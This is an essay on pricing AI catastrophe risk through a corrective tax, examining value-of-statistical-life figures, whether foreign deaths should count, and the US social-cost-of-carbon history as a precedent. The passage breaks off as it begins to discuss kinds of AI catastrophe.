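# Domestic or global deaths in a national tax on AI catastrophe risk

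## What a tax on AI catastrophe risk would charge for

A tax on AI catastrophe risk would charge AI developers for the risk of mass death that their work creates for other people. It would be a corrective tax, a standard tool of public economics, applied to a harm that has not happened. The size of the tax would depend heavily on whose deaths the government counts and how much money it assigns to each one.

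An externality is an uncompensated cost that an activity imposes on outsiders and that prices do not reflect. Waisman (2026), in *At Risk with No Benefit*, gives the example of a person who breathes in pollutants from a nearby factory and may gain nothing from its operations. The factory's owners pay for fuel and labor but not for that person's risk of dying early, so they produce more than they would if they bore the full cost. In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxes to correct this problem. A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, equals the harm an activity does to outsiders. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, write that the tax on each additional unit of the activity should roughly equal what that unit costs everyone else. The tax does not ban the activity, so a firm can carry on and pay, cut back, switch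 to something less harmful, or raise its prices so that customers buy less.

Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, along with harms such as higher electricity bills, lost jobs and cyberattacks. They mean irreversible damage on a very large scale, caused either by people losing control of AI systems or by someone using one to build, for example, a biological weapon. The firms that develop the most capable models keep the profits, while the danger reaches everyone, including people in countries that have no AI industry and would receive none of the tax revenue.

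### Building the charge

The calculation starts from one unit of the taxed activity, which could be a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) or a fixed quantity of computing. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists three possible bases for a corrective tax on AI: data-center electricity, carbon emissions, and FLOPs (floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs). For catastrophe risk, the computing used in training seems the most natural of these. Faivre and Cen advise taxing close to production when production itself causes the harm and the harm is irreversible. They also note that a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, would mostly miss the training stage. Computing is still a rough proxy for risk, because two runs of equal size can produce models that differ enormously in how dangerous they are. A flat rate per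 FLOP would therefore overcharge some developers and undercharge others.

The charge on each unit is the probability of catastrophe that the unit adds, multiplied by the number of people the catastrophe would kill and by the money value of each death.

The added probability is the chance of catastrophe if the run goes ahead minus the chance if it does not. It is much smaller than the overall probability of an AI catastrophe, and someone who thinks the overall probability is high can consistently think that most single runs add very little to it. Work that makes AI safer could have a negative added probability, in which case it would receive a subsidy under the same calculation.

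Expected deaths are the added probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If one training run raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a billion, and about eight billion people are alive, the run adds eight expected deaths. This figure is an average, since the run will almost certainly kill nobody but has a very small chance of killing everybody.

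The added probability is by far the least certain of the three numbers. Faivre and Cen describe the expected harm from frontier development as inherently speculative, because rare events are hard to quantify before they happen. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, is more optimistic about quantifying them. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

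### The value of a statistical life

The third number is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total people would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives an example in which each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying over the next year. Removing that risk for all of them prevents one death on average, so the group's VSL is 100,000 × $100, or $10 million. EPA stresses that the VSL is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

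Economists mostly infer such figures from wages. If workers in a riskier job face an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and earn $1,000 more for it, this implies a VSL of $10 million. Other studies ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) draws on 26 estimates from studies published between 1974 and 1991. The estimates range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars, and EPA's central value is $10.7 million.

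Other US agencies use higher and more recent numbers. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) puts the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services uses a central estimate of $14.1 million in 2025 dollars, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). A US charge that followed current practice would therefore value an American death at about $14 million, though the HHS range would support values from roughly half to one and a half times that.

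EPA, however, has stopped putting dollar values on the benefits of its air-pollution rules. The research institute Resources for the Future rebuts that decision point by point in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) put the VSL that EPA no longer applies in those rules at about $11.7 million. If a catastrophe tax followed EPA's example and put no value on deaths, its formula would give a charge of zero.

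EPA's regulations typically change a person's yearly risk of death by no more than one in a thousand, and EPA cautions that applying a value of a statistical life (VSL) estimated from ordinary risks to catastrophic ones may introduce bias. One training run might also add only a tiny risk for each person, but the same event could kill everyone at once. Workers in dangerous jobs mostly die one at a time, so studies of those jobs are poor evidence of what people would pay to prevent the death of everyone they know.

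### Where the two choices enter

The formula needs only a few symbols. It combines standard parts and does not come from any published AI tax proposal. Write T for the charge on one unit of the taxed activity and Δp for the probability of catastrophe that the unit adds. Let D be the number of people the catastrophe would kill in a given country and v the value of each of those deaths, with the subscript h for the home country, which levies the tax, and numbers for all the others. Counting every country, the charge is

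T = Δp × (D_h × v_h + D_1 × v_1 + D_2 × v_2 + …)

The choice of whose deaths to count decides which terms stay inside the brackets. In cost-benefit analysis this is a question of standing: a person has standing if the government counts that person's gains and losses. If only residents of the taxing country have it, every term after the first disappears and what remains is the domestic charge:

T = Δp × D_h × v_h

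If everyone has standing, all the terms stay and the result is the global charge. US agencies have faced the same choice over carbon dioxide since 2010 and have changed their decision more than once.

The choice of what each death is worth decides whether the v's differ. Under uniform valuation they are all the same. With the home country's VSL as the common figure, the global charge becomes

T = Δp × v_h × (D_h + D_1 + D_2 + …)

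Under income-adjusted valuation, each v rises with income in the victim's country, so deaths in poor countries add much less to the total. Within the United States, EPA recommends one figure for everybody, whatever their age or income. Its science advisers supported raising the VSL as the whole population grows richer, but not adjusting it for income differences within that population.

The value placed on a foreign death affects the tax only if the government counts foreign deaths, since a purely domestic charge contains no foreign v. Δp multiplies every term, so it cancels in the ratio of the global charge to the domestic one. People whose estimates of a training run's danger differ a thousandfold will differ by the same factor on the tax, but they can still agree on how many times larger it becomes when foreign deaths count. The cancellation is exact for a single kind of catastrophe. If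 some disasters would stay within one region and others would reach the whole world, each kind needs its own Δp and death toll, and the ratio then depends on the mix.

The main calculations count only deaths among people alive today. They leave out injuries, destroyed property, and the generations who would never be born if humanity went extinct, whom Faivre and Cen include among those bearing the risk. Adding any of these would raise the charge, and adding future generations could raise it beyond anything a tax could collect.

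### AI taxes proposed by late 2026

Legislators have proposed many taxes on AI, nearly all of them for reasons other than catastrophe risk. The largest group responds to the prospect of lost jobs. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) describes an excise tax on tokens that would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care as automation spreads. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Other proposals concern data centers. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to the electricity data centers use, and Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a draft from Senator Ron Wyden that would end federal tax breaks for data centers. Bloomberg Government's *Nations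 Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that the levies under discussion outside the United States are also mostly about displaced workers, and that their sponsors struggle to define what they would tax.

The tax base in Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, "computational processing", looks most like the one a catastrophe tax would need. But, as Leahey (2026) notes, the bill defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data. This measures the amount of data, which indicates little about how much arithmetic went into training a model and even less about how dangerous the model is.

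Little of this activity concerns mass death, as two surveys from the second half of 2026 show. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, sorts its options into taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI companies and their products, and automation, plus general tax reforms. Their aims include revenue, fairness to communities near data centers, fewer layoffs and a check on concentrated power. The paper does not name catastrophe risk as the target of any of them. Faivre and Cen (July 2026) do address that risk, but they suggest a tax on excess or windfall profits, which they acknowledge does not price the harm at the margin. Such a tax would take money from the firms that gain most from large models, but it would not make a dangerous run cost more than a safe one that earned the same profit.

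No known bill or published proposal sets the rate of a tax on AI catastrophe risk by expected deaths. One may exist, but a government wanting such a rate would have no known worked example from AI policy to copy.

### Whether a corrective tax is enough

A corrective tax may also be the wrong instrument, or at least an incomplete one. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models one developer and a population of households over two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its product to everyone or try it on a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. In the second, it releases the product widely or withdraws it. The model's central assumptions are that developers are more optimistic about the harm than the rest of society, and that the regulator cannot see how optimistic any particular developer is.

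A tax on harm after it occurs works well in this model if everyone holds the same beliefs. But an optimistic developer expects to owe little and releases products that society would rather hold back. Limited liability makes this worse because a firm ignores any damages beyond what it could pay. For a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity, this objection seems decisive, because no firm could pay the tax and the tax office might not survive to collect it. The tax therefore has to be charged beforehand, on expected deaths.

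A tax on expected harm has a different weakness. An optimistic developer thinks a trial will probably clear its product for a profitable release, so it wants a larger trial than the regulator does. The regulator would have to charge optimists more to correct for this, but developers who knew that would pretend to be pessimistic. The best the regulator can do with a flat tax per license is to set it for the average developer, which leaves some trials too large and others too small. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator does better by capping the size of the trial and then approving or refusing full release based on the evidence.

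The result is narrower than it sounds. In their model, a flat tax still leads to the right decision on final release, because the regulator can set it at zero for a beneficial product and take all the revenue from a harmful one. They also show that a tax schedule with sudden jumps would match the approval system if it confiscated the revenue of any developer who departed from the efficient choice, though such a tax is effectively a prohibition. The advantage of trials also depends on being able to withdraw the product. Where release is irreversible, the best policy in the model is to permit products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest.

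The question of whose deaths count would remain if an approval system replaced the tax. In the model, the regulator weighs a product's benefits against its expected harm to every household in a single country. A regulator who also counted households abroad would calculate a larger expected harm from the same product, and would therefore reject more products.

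## How US climate policy switched between global and domestic damages

Since 2008, US agencies have counted climate damage abroad, left it out, counted it again, and then mostly stopped putting a dollar value on climate damage. This history is the closest precedent for choosing between a domestic and a global charge on AI, because carbon dioxide released in one country harms people in all the others.

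The dispute is about the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide causes. This figure corresponds to T in the formula for the AI charge, because a government that wanted a corrective tax on emissions would set the rate equal to it. The United States has no such tax, but its agencies have used the figure to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost, multiplying it by the number of tonnes the regulation would prevent.

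Most of the damage comes decades after the emission, so the figure also depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce future losses to compare them with present ones. Administrations have tended to change the discount rate and the geographic scope together, which makes it easy to mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

### The 2003 guidance and the first carbon figures

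In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal regulation, issued Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. OMB told agencies to base their main analysis on gains and losses to US citizens and residents, and to list any effects in other countries separately, as Hay and Xie recount in *Circular A-4* (2023). Agencies could therefore study foreign effects but not include them in the main total, which did cover foreigners living in the United States.

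Before climate rules, US agencies rarely faced the question of whether to count benefits to people abroad. Gayer and Viscusi (2016), in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits*, know of only one earlier analysis that did so, a 1980 Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of uranium mills that included health effects in Canada and Mexico. The commission also estimated effects in Europe and Asia but left them out of the total. When EPA wrote the final rule on uranium waste in 1983, it counted no benefits abroad.

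US agencies did not usually put a dollar value on carbon dioxide emissions until a court objected. In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets fuel economy standards, argued that the benefits of lower emissions were too uncertain to price. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in 2007 and wrote that the value "is certainly not zero". Agencies then began to produce their own figures, and *Think Global*, by Howard and Schwartz, describes how little those figures agreed.

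The Department of Energy used $0 to $20 a tonne in 2008, counting only damage to the United States. NHTSA proposed $7 the same year. It treated $14, an estimate of worldwide damage, as the upper limit for US damage and took the midpoint between that and zero. A year later NHTSA switched to two figures, $2 for domestic damage and $33 for global damage. EPA had also published both kinds of estimate while George W. Bush was still president, with global damage at $40 or $68 and domestic damage at $1 or $4, depending on the discount rate. By EPA's numbers, a tonne did 17 to 40 times as much damage worldwide as in the United States. NHTSA concluded that no single agency could settle the matter and asked the administration to do it.

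### A global figure, 2010 to 2016

The Obama administration convened an interagency working group in 2009. The following year the group estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $5, $21, $35 and $65 in 2007 dollars. The four estimates differed mainly in their discount rates, and all of them counted damage worldwide. The group also used one climate model and the US share of world output to put the US share of that damage at 7 to 23 percent, a range it called "approximate, provisional, and highly speculative".

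Agencies came to present only the global figure. Gayer and Viscusi, who favor a domestic count, object that this broke with Circular A-4, under which agencies should have put the domestic total first and reported any foreign benefits separately. After several updates, the global figure at a 3 percent discount rate was $49 for a tonne emitted in 2020 and $59 for one emitted in 2030, in 2016 dollars.

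EPA's 2014 proposal to limit carbon dioxide from existing power plants, known as the Clean Power Plan, shows what scope could do to a major rule. EPA estimated that the rule would bring $30 billion in climate benefits in 2030, at a 3 percent discount rate, and cost $7.3 billion to comply with. Gayer and Viscusi applied the working group's range for the US share:

- 7 percent of $30 billion is $2.1 billion, which is $5.2 billion less than the cost.
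- 23 percent of $30 billion is $6.9 billion, which is $0.4 billion less than the cost.

The rule's global climate benefits exceeded its cost by $22.7 billion. Its domestic climate benefits were less than the cost across the whole range, though only slightly at the top. On their own, they would have covered the cost if the US share had been a little over 24 percent.

EPA also claimed large health benefits for the rule, because power plants that burn less coal emit less soot and fewer of the gases that form ozone. Gayer and Viscusi accept that the climate benefits were not critical to the overall result. Cleaner air mostly helps people who live near the plants, so the health benefits would have remained under a domestic count. The formula for the AI charge has no second benefit of this kind, so a switch between global and domestic deaths would directly change the rate.

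The choice between global and domestic damages mattered even less for other rules. NHTSA estimated that its fuel economy standards for cars and light trucks would bring $45.6 billion in climate benefits, of which $3.2 billion to $10.7 billion was domestic. The standards would cost $132.1 billion, far more than either the global or the domestic figure, so justifying them depended on other benefits such as fuel savings.

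In at least one case, though, an agency reported that its preferred option depended on whether it counted domestic or global damage. A court had ordered the US Forest Service to consider the climate costs of opening new coal mines on federal land in Colorado. In its 2015 draft, the Forest Service wrote that the mines were acceptable or neutral if only damage to the US population mattered, but that doing nothing might be better if damage elsewhere counted too. It proposed to go ahead with the mines. The final version in 2016 kept only the global estimate, but by then the Forest Service had lowered its estimate of the emissions, and it still recommended approval.

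### Domestic figures, 2017 to 2020

President Trump disbanded the working group in 2017 with Executive Order 13783, withdrew its estimates and told agencies to follow the 2003 circular. EPA made new estimates with similar models but counted only damage to the United States and used the circular's default discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. In a 2019 rule on power plants, the estimate was $8 a tonne at 3 percent and $1 at 7 percent, in 2016 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025).

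Setting the $1 against the earlier figure of about $50 would greatly exaggerate the effect of scope. The two changes can be separated by holding one of them fixed:

- **Scope.** At a 3 percent discount rate and in the same dollars, the figure fell from between $49 and $59 (for emissions in 2020 and 2030) to $8. It became six or seven times smaller.
- **Discount rate.** With only domestic damage counted, moving from 3 to 7 percent cut the figure from $8 to $1. It became about eight times smaller, though rounding to whole dollars makes this ratio rough.

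Raising the discount rate therefore lowered the damage estimate about as much as leaving out the rest of the world. The Institute for Policy Integrity's *How Updated Climate Damage Values and Discount Rates Will Affect Regulatory Analysis* explains that at a 7 percent rate, damage 50 years away loses about 97 percent of its value. A $100 loss then counts as $3.39 today, compared with $22.81 at 3 percent.

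A charge on AI catastrophe risk might be much less sensitive to the discount rate than a carbon charge, because the harm could come sooner. For a catastrophe five years away, $100 of loss counts as about $71 at 7 percent and $86 at 3 percent. Moving between those rates would change the charge by around a fifth, so the choice between global and domestic damages would matter much more. For a catastrophe expected late in the century, the discount rate would matter about as much as it does for carbon.

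### Global figures again, 2021 to 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 13990 brought the working group back in 2021. The group restored its earlier global estimates and adjusted them for inflation. At a discount rate of 2.5 percent, its estimate for a tonne emitted in 2030 was $89 in 2020 dollars, up from $50 in 2007 dollars in its 2010 estimates. Inflation explains part of the increase, and a 2013 update of the underlying models explains most of the rest.

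In 2023, EPA published higher estimates based on newer research. Its central figure was $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, at a discount rate of 2 percent. For a tonne emitted in 2030, the Congressional Research Service gives a range from $140 at 2.5 percent to $380 at 1.5 percent. EPA and the working group both counted damage worldwide, so the increase from the working group's $89 to EPA's $140 at 2.5 percent came from new methods and evidence, and the rest of the increase came from lower discount rates.

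EPA's $190 estimate is more than 20 times its 2019 estimate of $8. Counting global instead of domestic damages accounts for a factor of about six or seven, and newer damage estimates and a lower discount rate account for the rest. Attributing the whole difference to foreign damage would therefore make its effect on the price of carbon look about three times too large.

OMB also rewrote Circular A-4 in 2023. The April draft kept US citizens and residents as the focus of the main analysis "in many circumstances" but encouraged agencies to count effects on people abroad in other cases. Those effects might spill over into the United States or bear on its strategic interests, for instance, and counting them might help regulators in different countries cooperate. An agency that counted global effects in its main analysis could also omit the separate domestic total if it could not calculate one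 accurately or if showing it would mislead readers. The draft also offered methods for weighting gains and losses by income. In the final guidance, OMB recommended global estimates for greenhouse gases and a 2 percent discount rate for long-term effects.

| Date and source of the figure | Damage counted | Dollars per tonne | Discount rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, working group | Worldwide | $50 | 2.5% | 2030 emissions, 2007 dollars |
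| 2019, EPA | United States only | $8 | 3% | 2016 dollars |
| 2019, EPA | United States only | $1 | 7% | 2016 dollars |
| 2021, working group | Worldwide | $89 | 2.5% | 2030 emissions, 2020 dollars |
| 2023, EPA | Worldwide | $140 | 2.5% | 2030 emissions, 2020 dollars |
| 2023, EPA | Worldwide | $380 | 1.5% | 2030 emissions, 2020 dollars |

### What the courts held on scope

No court has set a general rule on whose damage an agency must count. The decisions have depended on the particular statute and on how well the agency explained its reasoning.

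An early case arose after EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989 without counting the cost to foreign countries, and a Canadian mining company objected. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit held that EPA did not have to consider effects on people outside the United States, noting that the Toxic Substances Control Act mentions the national economy but not international concerns. An agency may therefore leave out effects on foreigners under that law, but the court did not need to decide whether it may include them.

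In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), the Seventh Circuit held that the department "acted reasonably" when it used the global carbon figure to support efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. Manufacturers had objected that the department compared benefits to the whole world with costs to the United States, under a statute about national energy conservation. Howard and Schwartz, who welcome the ruling, took part in the case through the Institute for Policy Integrity, where both work, and the court credited their brief. The decision allows a global count under this one statute but does not require it.

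A federal district court in California went further in *California v. Bernhardt* (2020). The Interior Department had relied on a domestic-only estimate of methane's social cost when it repealed limits on the methane that oil and gas companies waste on public land. The judge threw out the repeal, partly because she found the estimate arbitrary. She found that it departed from the best available science and overlooked ways in which damage abroad reaches Americans, such as harm to US citizens living overseas and to US companies' foreign assets. This is the strongest ruling against a domestic count, but a trial court's decisions do not bind other judges. The reasoning also gives more support to a fuller count of harm to Americans than to counting harm to foreigners for their own sake.

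Opponents of the global figure won briefly in *Louisiana v. Biden*. In February 2022 a federal judge in Louisiana barred agencies from using the working group's 2021 estimates, in part because they included global effects. The Fifth Circuit suspended the order a month later. In 2023 it dismissed the case for lack of legal standing, because the states had not shown that the estimates themselves injured them, and so it did not decide whether agencies could count global effects.

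Challengers of the Clean Power Plan had raised that question too, arguing that the Clean Air Act has an exclusively domestic purpose. Their case ended without a ruling after EPA replaced the plan.

Agencies have so far been able to choose between domestic and global damages because the statutes contain little about foreign effects. In 2010, the working group called the relevant laws "usually ambiguous" and concluded that they allowed either measure. That discretion may be shrinking, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A future court might therefore decide the scope of a climate or AI law itself. Congress could prevent this by writing the scope into the law. Since a new federal tax requires an act of Congress, that act could specify whose deaths count. If it doesn't, the rate could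 change several-fold with each new president, judging by the record on carbon.

### The 2025 instruction not to price emissions

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14154. It disbanded the working group again, withdrew all its estimates and told agencies to return to the 2003 circular's guidance on discount rates and on domestic and international effects. It also directed EPA to consider dropping the social cost of carbon from federal decisions.

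Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the OMB office that reviews regulations, issued the more detailed instructions on May 5, 2025 in memorandum M-25-27, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. Under the memorandum, agencies should first check whether a statute requires them to consider greenhouse gas emissions. If none does, they should remove emissions from their own rules and guidance. If one does, they should do the minimum the statute demands and look only at domestic effects, unless the law requires a wider analysis. Even agencies that estimate the tonnes of emissions because an appeals court has said they must should not convert those tonnes into dollars.

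Clark's reason is uncertainty. The memorandum lists eight sources, including future economic growth, population, technology, the choice of discount rate, and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. Clark argues that dollar figures this uncertain would mislead the public and cause agencies to weigh them against much better-known costs. He expects the occasions for a monetized analysis to be "few to none".

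Omitting the monetary figure matters more in practice than counting only domestic effects. A domestic figure of $8 still gives a regulator a reason to prevent emissions that are cheap to prevent, while a missing figure counts as zero in the final sum. The Ninth Circuit rejected that outcome in 2007. Clark responds that no Supreme Court decision requires agencies to monetize emissions. Clark also advises agencies that lose on this point in an appeals court to ask the Department of Justice about nonacquiescence, in which the government declines to follow an appeals court's ruling in other cases.

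His argument from uncertainty would apply even more strongly to AI, and an administration that followed M-25-27 would reject a catastrophe charge before considering whose deaths to count.

The memorandum binds only federal agencies. In 2020, New York's environmental department adopted a social cost of carbon based on global damages for state decisions. In Virginia, the governor's new energy plan includes language on the social cost of carbon, as Pope reports in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (2026).

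### The 2026 repeal of the endangerment finding

On February 12, 2026, EPA repealed the endangerment finding, its 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. It also repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks. EPA says in its summary, *Final Rule* (2026), that the repeal will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion.

One of the several legal reasons EPA gave would exclude even the domestic damage from carbon dioxide. EPA now reads the relevant section of the Clean Air Act as covering only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure, whereas carbon dioxide harms Americans through its effect on the global atmosphere. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) examines and criticizes this reading. If an AI statute had the same limit, a regulator could act against a disaster confined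 to one city but not against one that killed everyone in the world.

EPA also called the vehicle standards futile because they would lower global temperatures by only a tiny fraction of a degree. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) notes that EPA took a different view in 2009, when vehicles covered by the finding produced about 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, more than most countries did. A corrective tax is meant for harms that are individually small but add up, so a training run that adds very little catastrophe risk should still face a small charge. The futility argument would rule out that charge.

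EPA put no dollar value on climate damage or, as in its other air-pollution rules, on the health effects of dirtier air. The four scenarios in its cost-benefit analysis use different assumptions about fuel and range from a net cost of $180 billion to a net benefit of $920 billion through 2055. The $1.3 trillion in savings leaves out the costs to drivers. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) found almost $1.5 trillion of these costs in a table in the rule, mainly for fuel, repairs and insurance. In the scenario with standard fuel prices, the repeal therefore has a net cost even when climate damage is valued at zero.

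In August 2026, Linn and McCormack, two economists at Resources for the Future, replied with their own model of the car market in *Losing the Endangerment Finding*. They estimate that repealing the standards for cars and light trucks will do $1.4 trillion in climate damage and leave society $710 billion worse off through 2050. (The organization's page introducing the series gives the loss as more than $800 billion.) EPA had argued that the temperature change from the repeal would be small compared with the uncertainty. Linn and McCormack answer that small changes from many policies add up, and that an analysis should state the uncertainty and still include the damage.

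Their headline describes the $1.4 trillion as a cost to Americans, but the estimate almost certainly counts damage worldwide. EPA expects the repeal to add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions from all vehicles through 2055. Dividing $1.4 trillion by that number gives about $170 a tonne, which is close to EPA's global figures from 2023 and about 20 times its domestic figure of $8.

Linn and McCormack do not calculate the effect of counting only domestic damage, but it can be worked out from their published numbers. In their model, the repeal costs consumers $170 billion and adds $864 billion to manufacturers' profits, a gain of $694 billion before climate damage. Subtracting $1.4 trillion in global climate damage turns this into a loss of about $710 billion. If only 7 to 23 percent of that damage falls on the United States, as the working group estimated in 2010, a domestic count subtracts $98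 billion to $322 billion, leaving a net gain of roughly $370 billion to $600 billion. The US share would have to be about half for the damage to cancel the gain.

Whether the repeal passes this test therefore depends on whether climate damages are counted globally or only domestically. The same choice determined whether the Clean Power Plan's climate benefits covered its costs. Local air pollution could again reverse the result. Resources for the Future estimates that dirtier air from the vehicle and power plant rollbacks together would cause about $780 billion in harm. If most of that came from vehicles, the repeal's costs could exceed its benefits even if only domestic climate damages are counted.

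Opponents are also challenging the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April 2026, 24 state attorneys general and a group of environmental and health organizations petitioned EPA to reconsider it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

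## What share of the harm falls at home

The domestic results for the Clean Power Plan and for the 2026 repeal both depend on one range, the 7 to 23 percent of worldwide climate damage that the working group assigned to the United States in 2010. This percentage is the domestic share, the part of worldwide damage that falls on the country doing the counting. In the notation of the AI charge, it is

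s = (D_h × v_h) ÷ (D_h × v_h + D_1 × v_1 + D_2 × v_2 + …)

If a share s of the harm falls at home, the global charge is 1/s times the domestic charge. Counting everyone therefore doubles the tax when the share is 50 percent and multiplies it by 20 when the share is 5 percent. Errors in the share also matter more when it is small. An error of two percentage points hardly changes the ratio at 50 percent, but going from 4 to 2 percent doubles it.

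### Estimates for carbon

The working group estimated the US share of climate damage in two ways. One of its three economic models could separate the United States from the rest of the world, and in that model average US damage was 7 to 10 percent of the global total. The other method assumed that each country's damage is proportional to its economic output, which gave the United States 23 percent. This assumption ignores geography, since it assigns equal damage to a hot country and a cold one with equal output. Gayer and Viscusi add that 23 percent is probably too high, because the US share of world output is likely to fall over the decades in which the damage occurs.

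They convert the range into a factor of 4.2 to 14.3 and say that a global figure inflates a regulation's benefits by that much. The upper end is 1 ÷ 0.07. The lower end is 1 ÷ 0.237, because here they use 23.7 percent instead of 23. The arithmetic is correct, but "inflates" assumes that only benefits to Americans should count. Someone who disagreed could use the same numbers to argue that domestic figures are 4.2 to 14.3 times too small.

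The drop from global to domestic figures after 2017 implies a domestic share between the working group's two results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the figures in *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020). At a 3 percent discount rate, domestic damage was $7 of the $50 in global damage from a tonne emitted in 2020, and $11 of the $82 from one emitted in 2050, or 13 to 14 percent. From the same comparison, Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2023) report in *Seven Recommendations for Pricing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* that global damage is 7.3 times domestic damage.

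The report behind EPA's 2023 estimates used newer models, two of which can break damage down by country. For a tonne emitted in 2030, at a 2 percent discount rate, the Data-driven Spatial Climate Impact Model (DSCIM) estimates $14 of damage inside the United States out of $233 worldwide. The Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator (GIVE) estimates $16 out of $219. The US shares are 6 and 7 percent, at or slightly below the bottom of the 2010 range.

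EPA also ran a model that covers only the 48 contiguous states but includes more than 20 kinds of damage, among them wildfire smoke, hurricane winds and the flooding of coastal roads. It estimated $37 of damage a tonne. Dividing that by a global figure of about $230 would give a share of 16 percent, but the two figures are not comparable because the $37 includes kinds of damage that the global figure omits for every country. Including them would raise the global figure.

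*Economic Damages from Climate Change to U.S. Populations* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025), by EPA economists writing in their own names, has the same problem. They reran the three models with discounting fitted to US economic growth and got $14, $22 and $33. Combining the best evidence on each kind of damage gave about $40 or more. Starting instead from the effect of temperature on US economic output, and adding deaths from heat and cold, gave $31 to $85. Climate change may well cost Americans several times what the 2019 estimate implied. But these results have no matching worldwide total, so they cannot show that the US share is larger.

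Some critics doubt that anyone can estimate a domestic share well. In a 2017 passage that EPA quotes, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine warned that existing models focus on global totals and leave out important interactions among regions. They wrote that a proper domestic estimate would have to consider how climate damage in other countries, and those countries' responses to it, affect the United States. EPA cited such gaps as a reason to use only the global figure.

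Fraas and colleagues, who want agencies to publish both figures, find this unpersuasive. The global totals in DSCIM and GIVE are sums of local estimates, so any kind of damage missing from the local estimates is also missing from the totals. They also argue that the US estimates may be more accurate, since EPA derived its discount rate from US markets and applied it to the whole world. Their reply is stronger for missing kinds of damage than for damage that the models assign to the wrong country. When a flood destroys an American-owned factory in Thailand, a global total can include the loss correctly while the domestic share leaves it out.

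### Losses that return from abroad

EPA lists many ways climate damage abroad could affect Americans. US companies earn over 20 percent of their profits abroad, and foreign shares make up nearly 40 percent of the stocks that US pension funds hold. The US military has more than 500 sites in 45 foreign countries. Floods in Thailand in 2011 interrupted the supply of computer parts and cost the US company Western Digital $199 million. EPA also expects migration, political instability and conflict over resources to harm US security.

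The Institute for Policy Integrity's *Comments on the Consideration of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), which five environmental groups also signed, add financial effects. Countries that suffer climate damage would buy fewer American goods and have less money to lend to the United States, and a crisis in one economy can spread quickly to others. The losses can also reinforce one another, for example if migration causes political instability that leads to more migration.

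None of the three models that Kopits and colleagues used includes these losses. EPA cites one estimate for trade, from Schenker (2013), who found that climate damage passed on through trade from developing to developed countries could make up 16.4 percent of the total cost of climate change to the United States in 2100. If the models capture only the other 83.6 percent, their US figures should be about a fifth higher. The 6 and 7 percent shares would then become roughly 7 and 9 percent.

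The Institute for Policy Integrity goes further, arguing that agencies can use the global figure as a stand-in for all the losses that return to the United States. It quotes a 2018 paper by Ricke and colleagues, which suggests that countries' interests may be closer to global interests than their direct damage implies. That may be true, but if the direct share is 7 percent, returning losses would have to be about 13 times the direct damage for the global figure to measure harm to Americans. Schenker estimates that losses through trade are about a fifth of the direct damage. Migration, finance and war could add much more, but EPA gives no estimate that would bring the total near 13 times.

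### Four kinds of AI catastrophe

The AI charge counts only deaths, which makes the domestic share easier to calculate in some cases. It also excludes most of the items on EPA's list, such as lost profits and damaged bases. The illustrative calculations below assume a world population of eight billion and a US population of 330 million, the figure used in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

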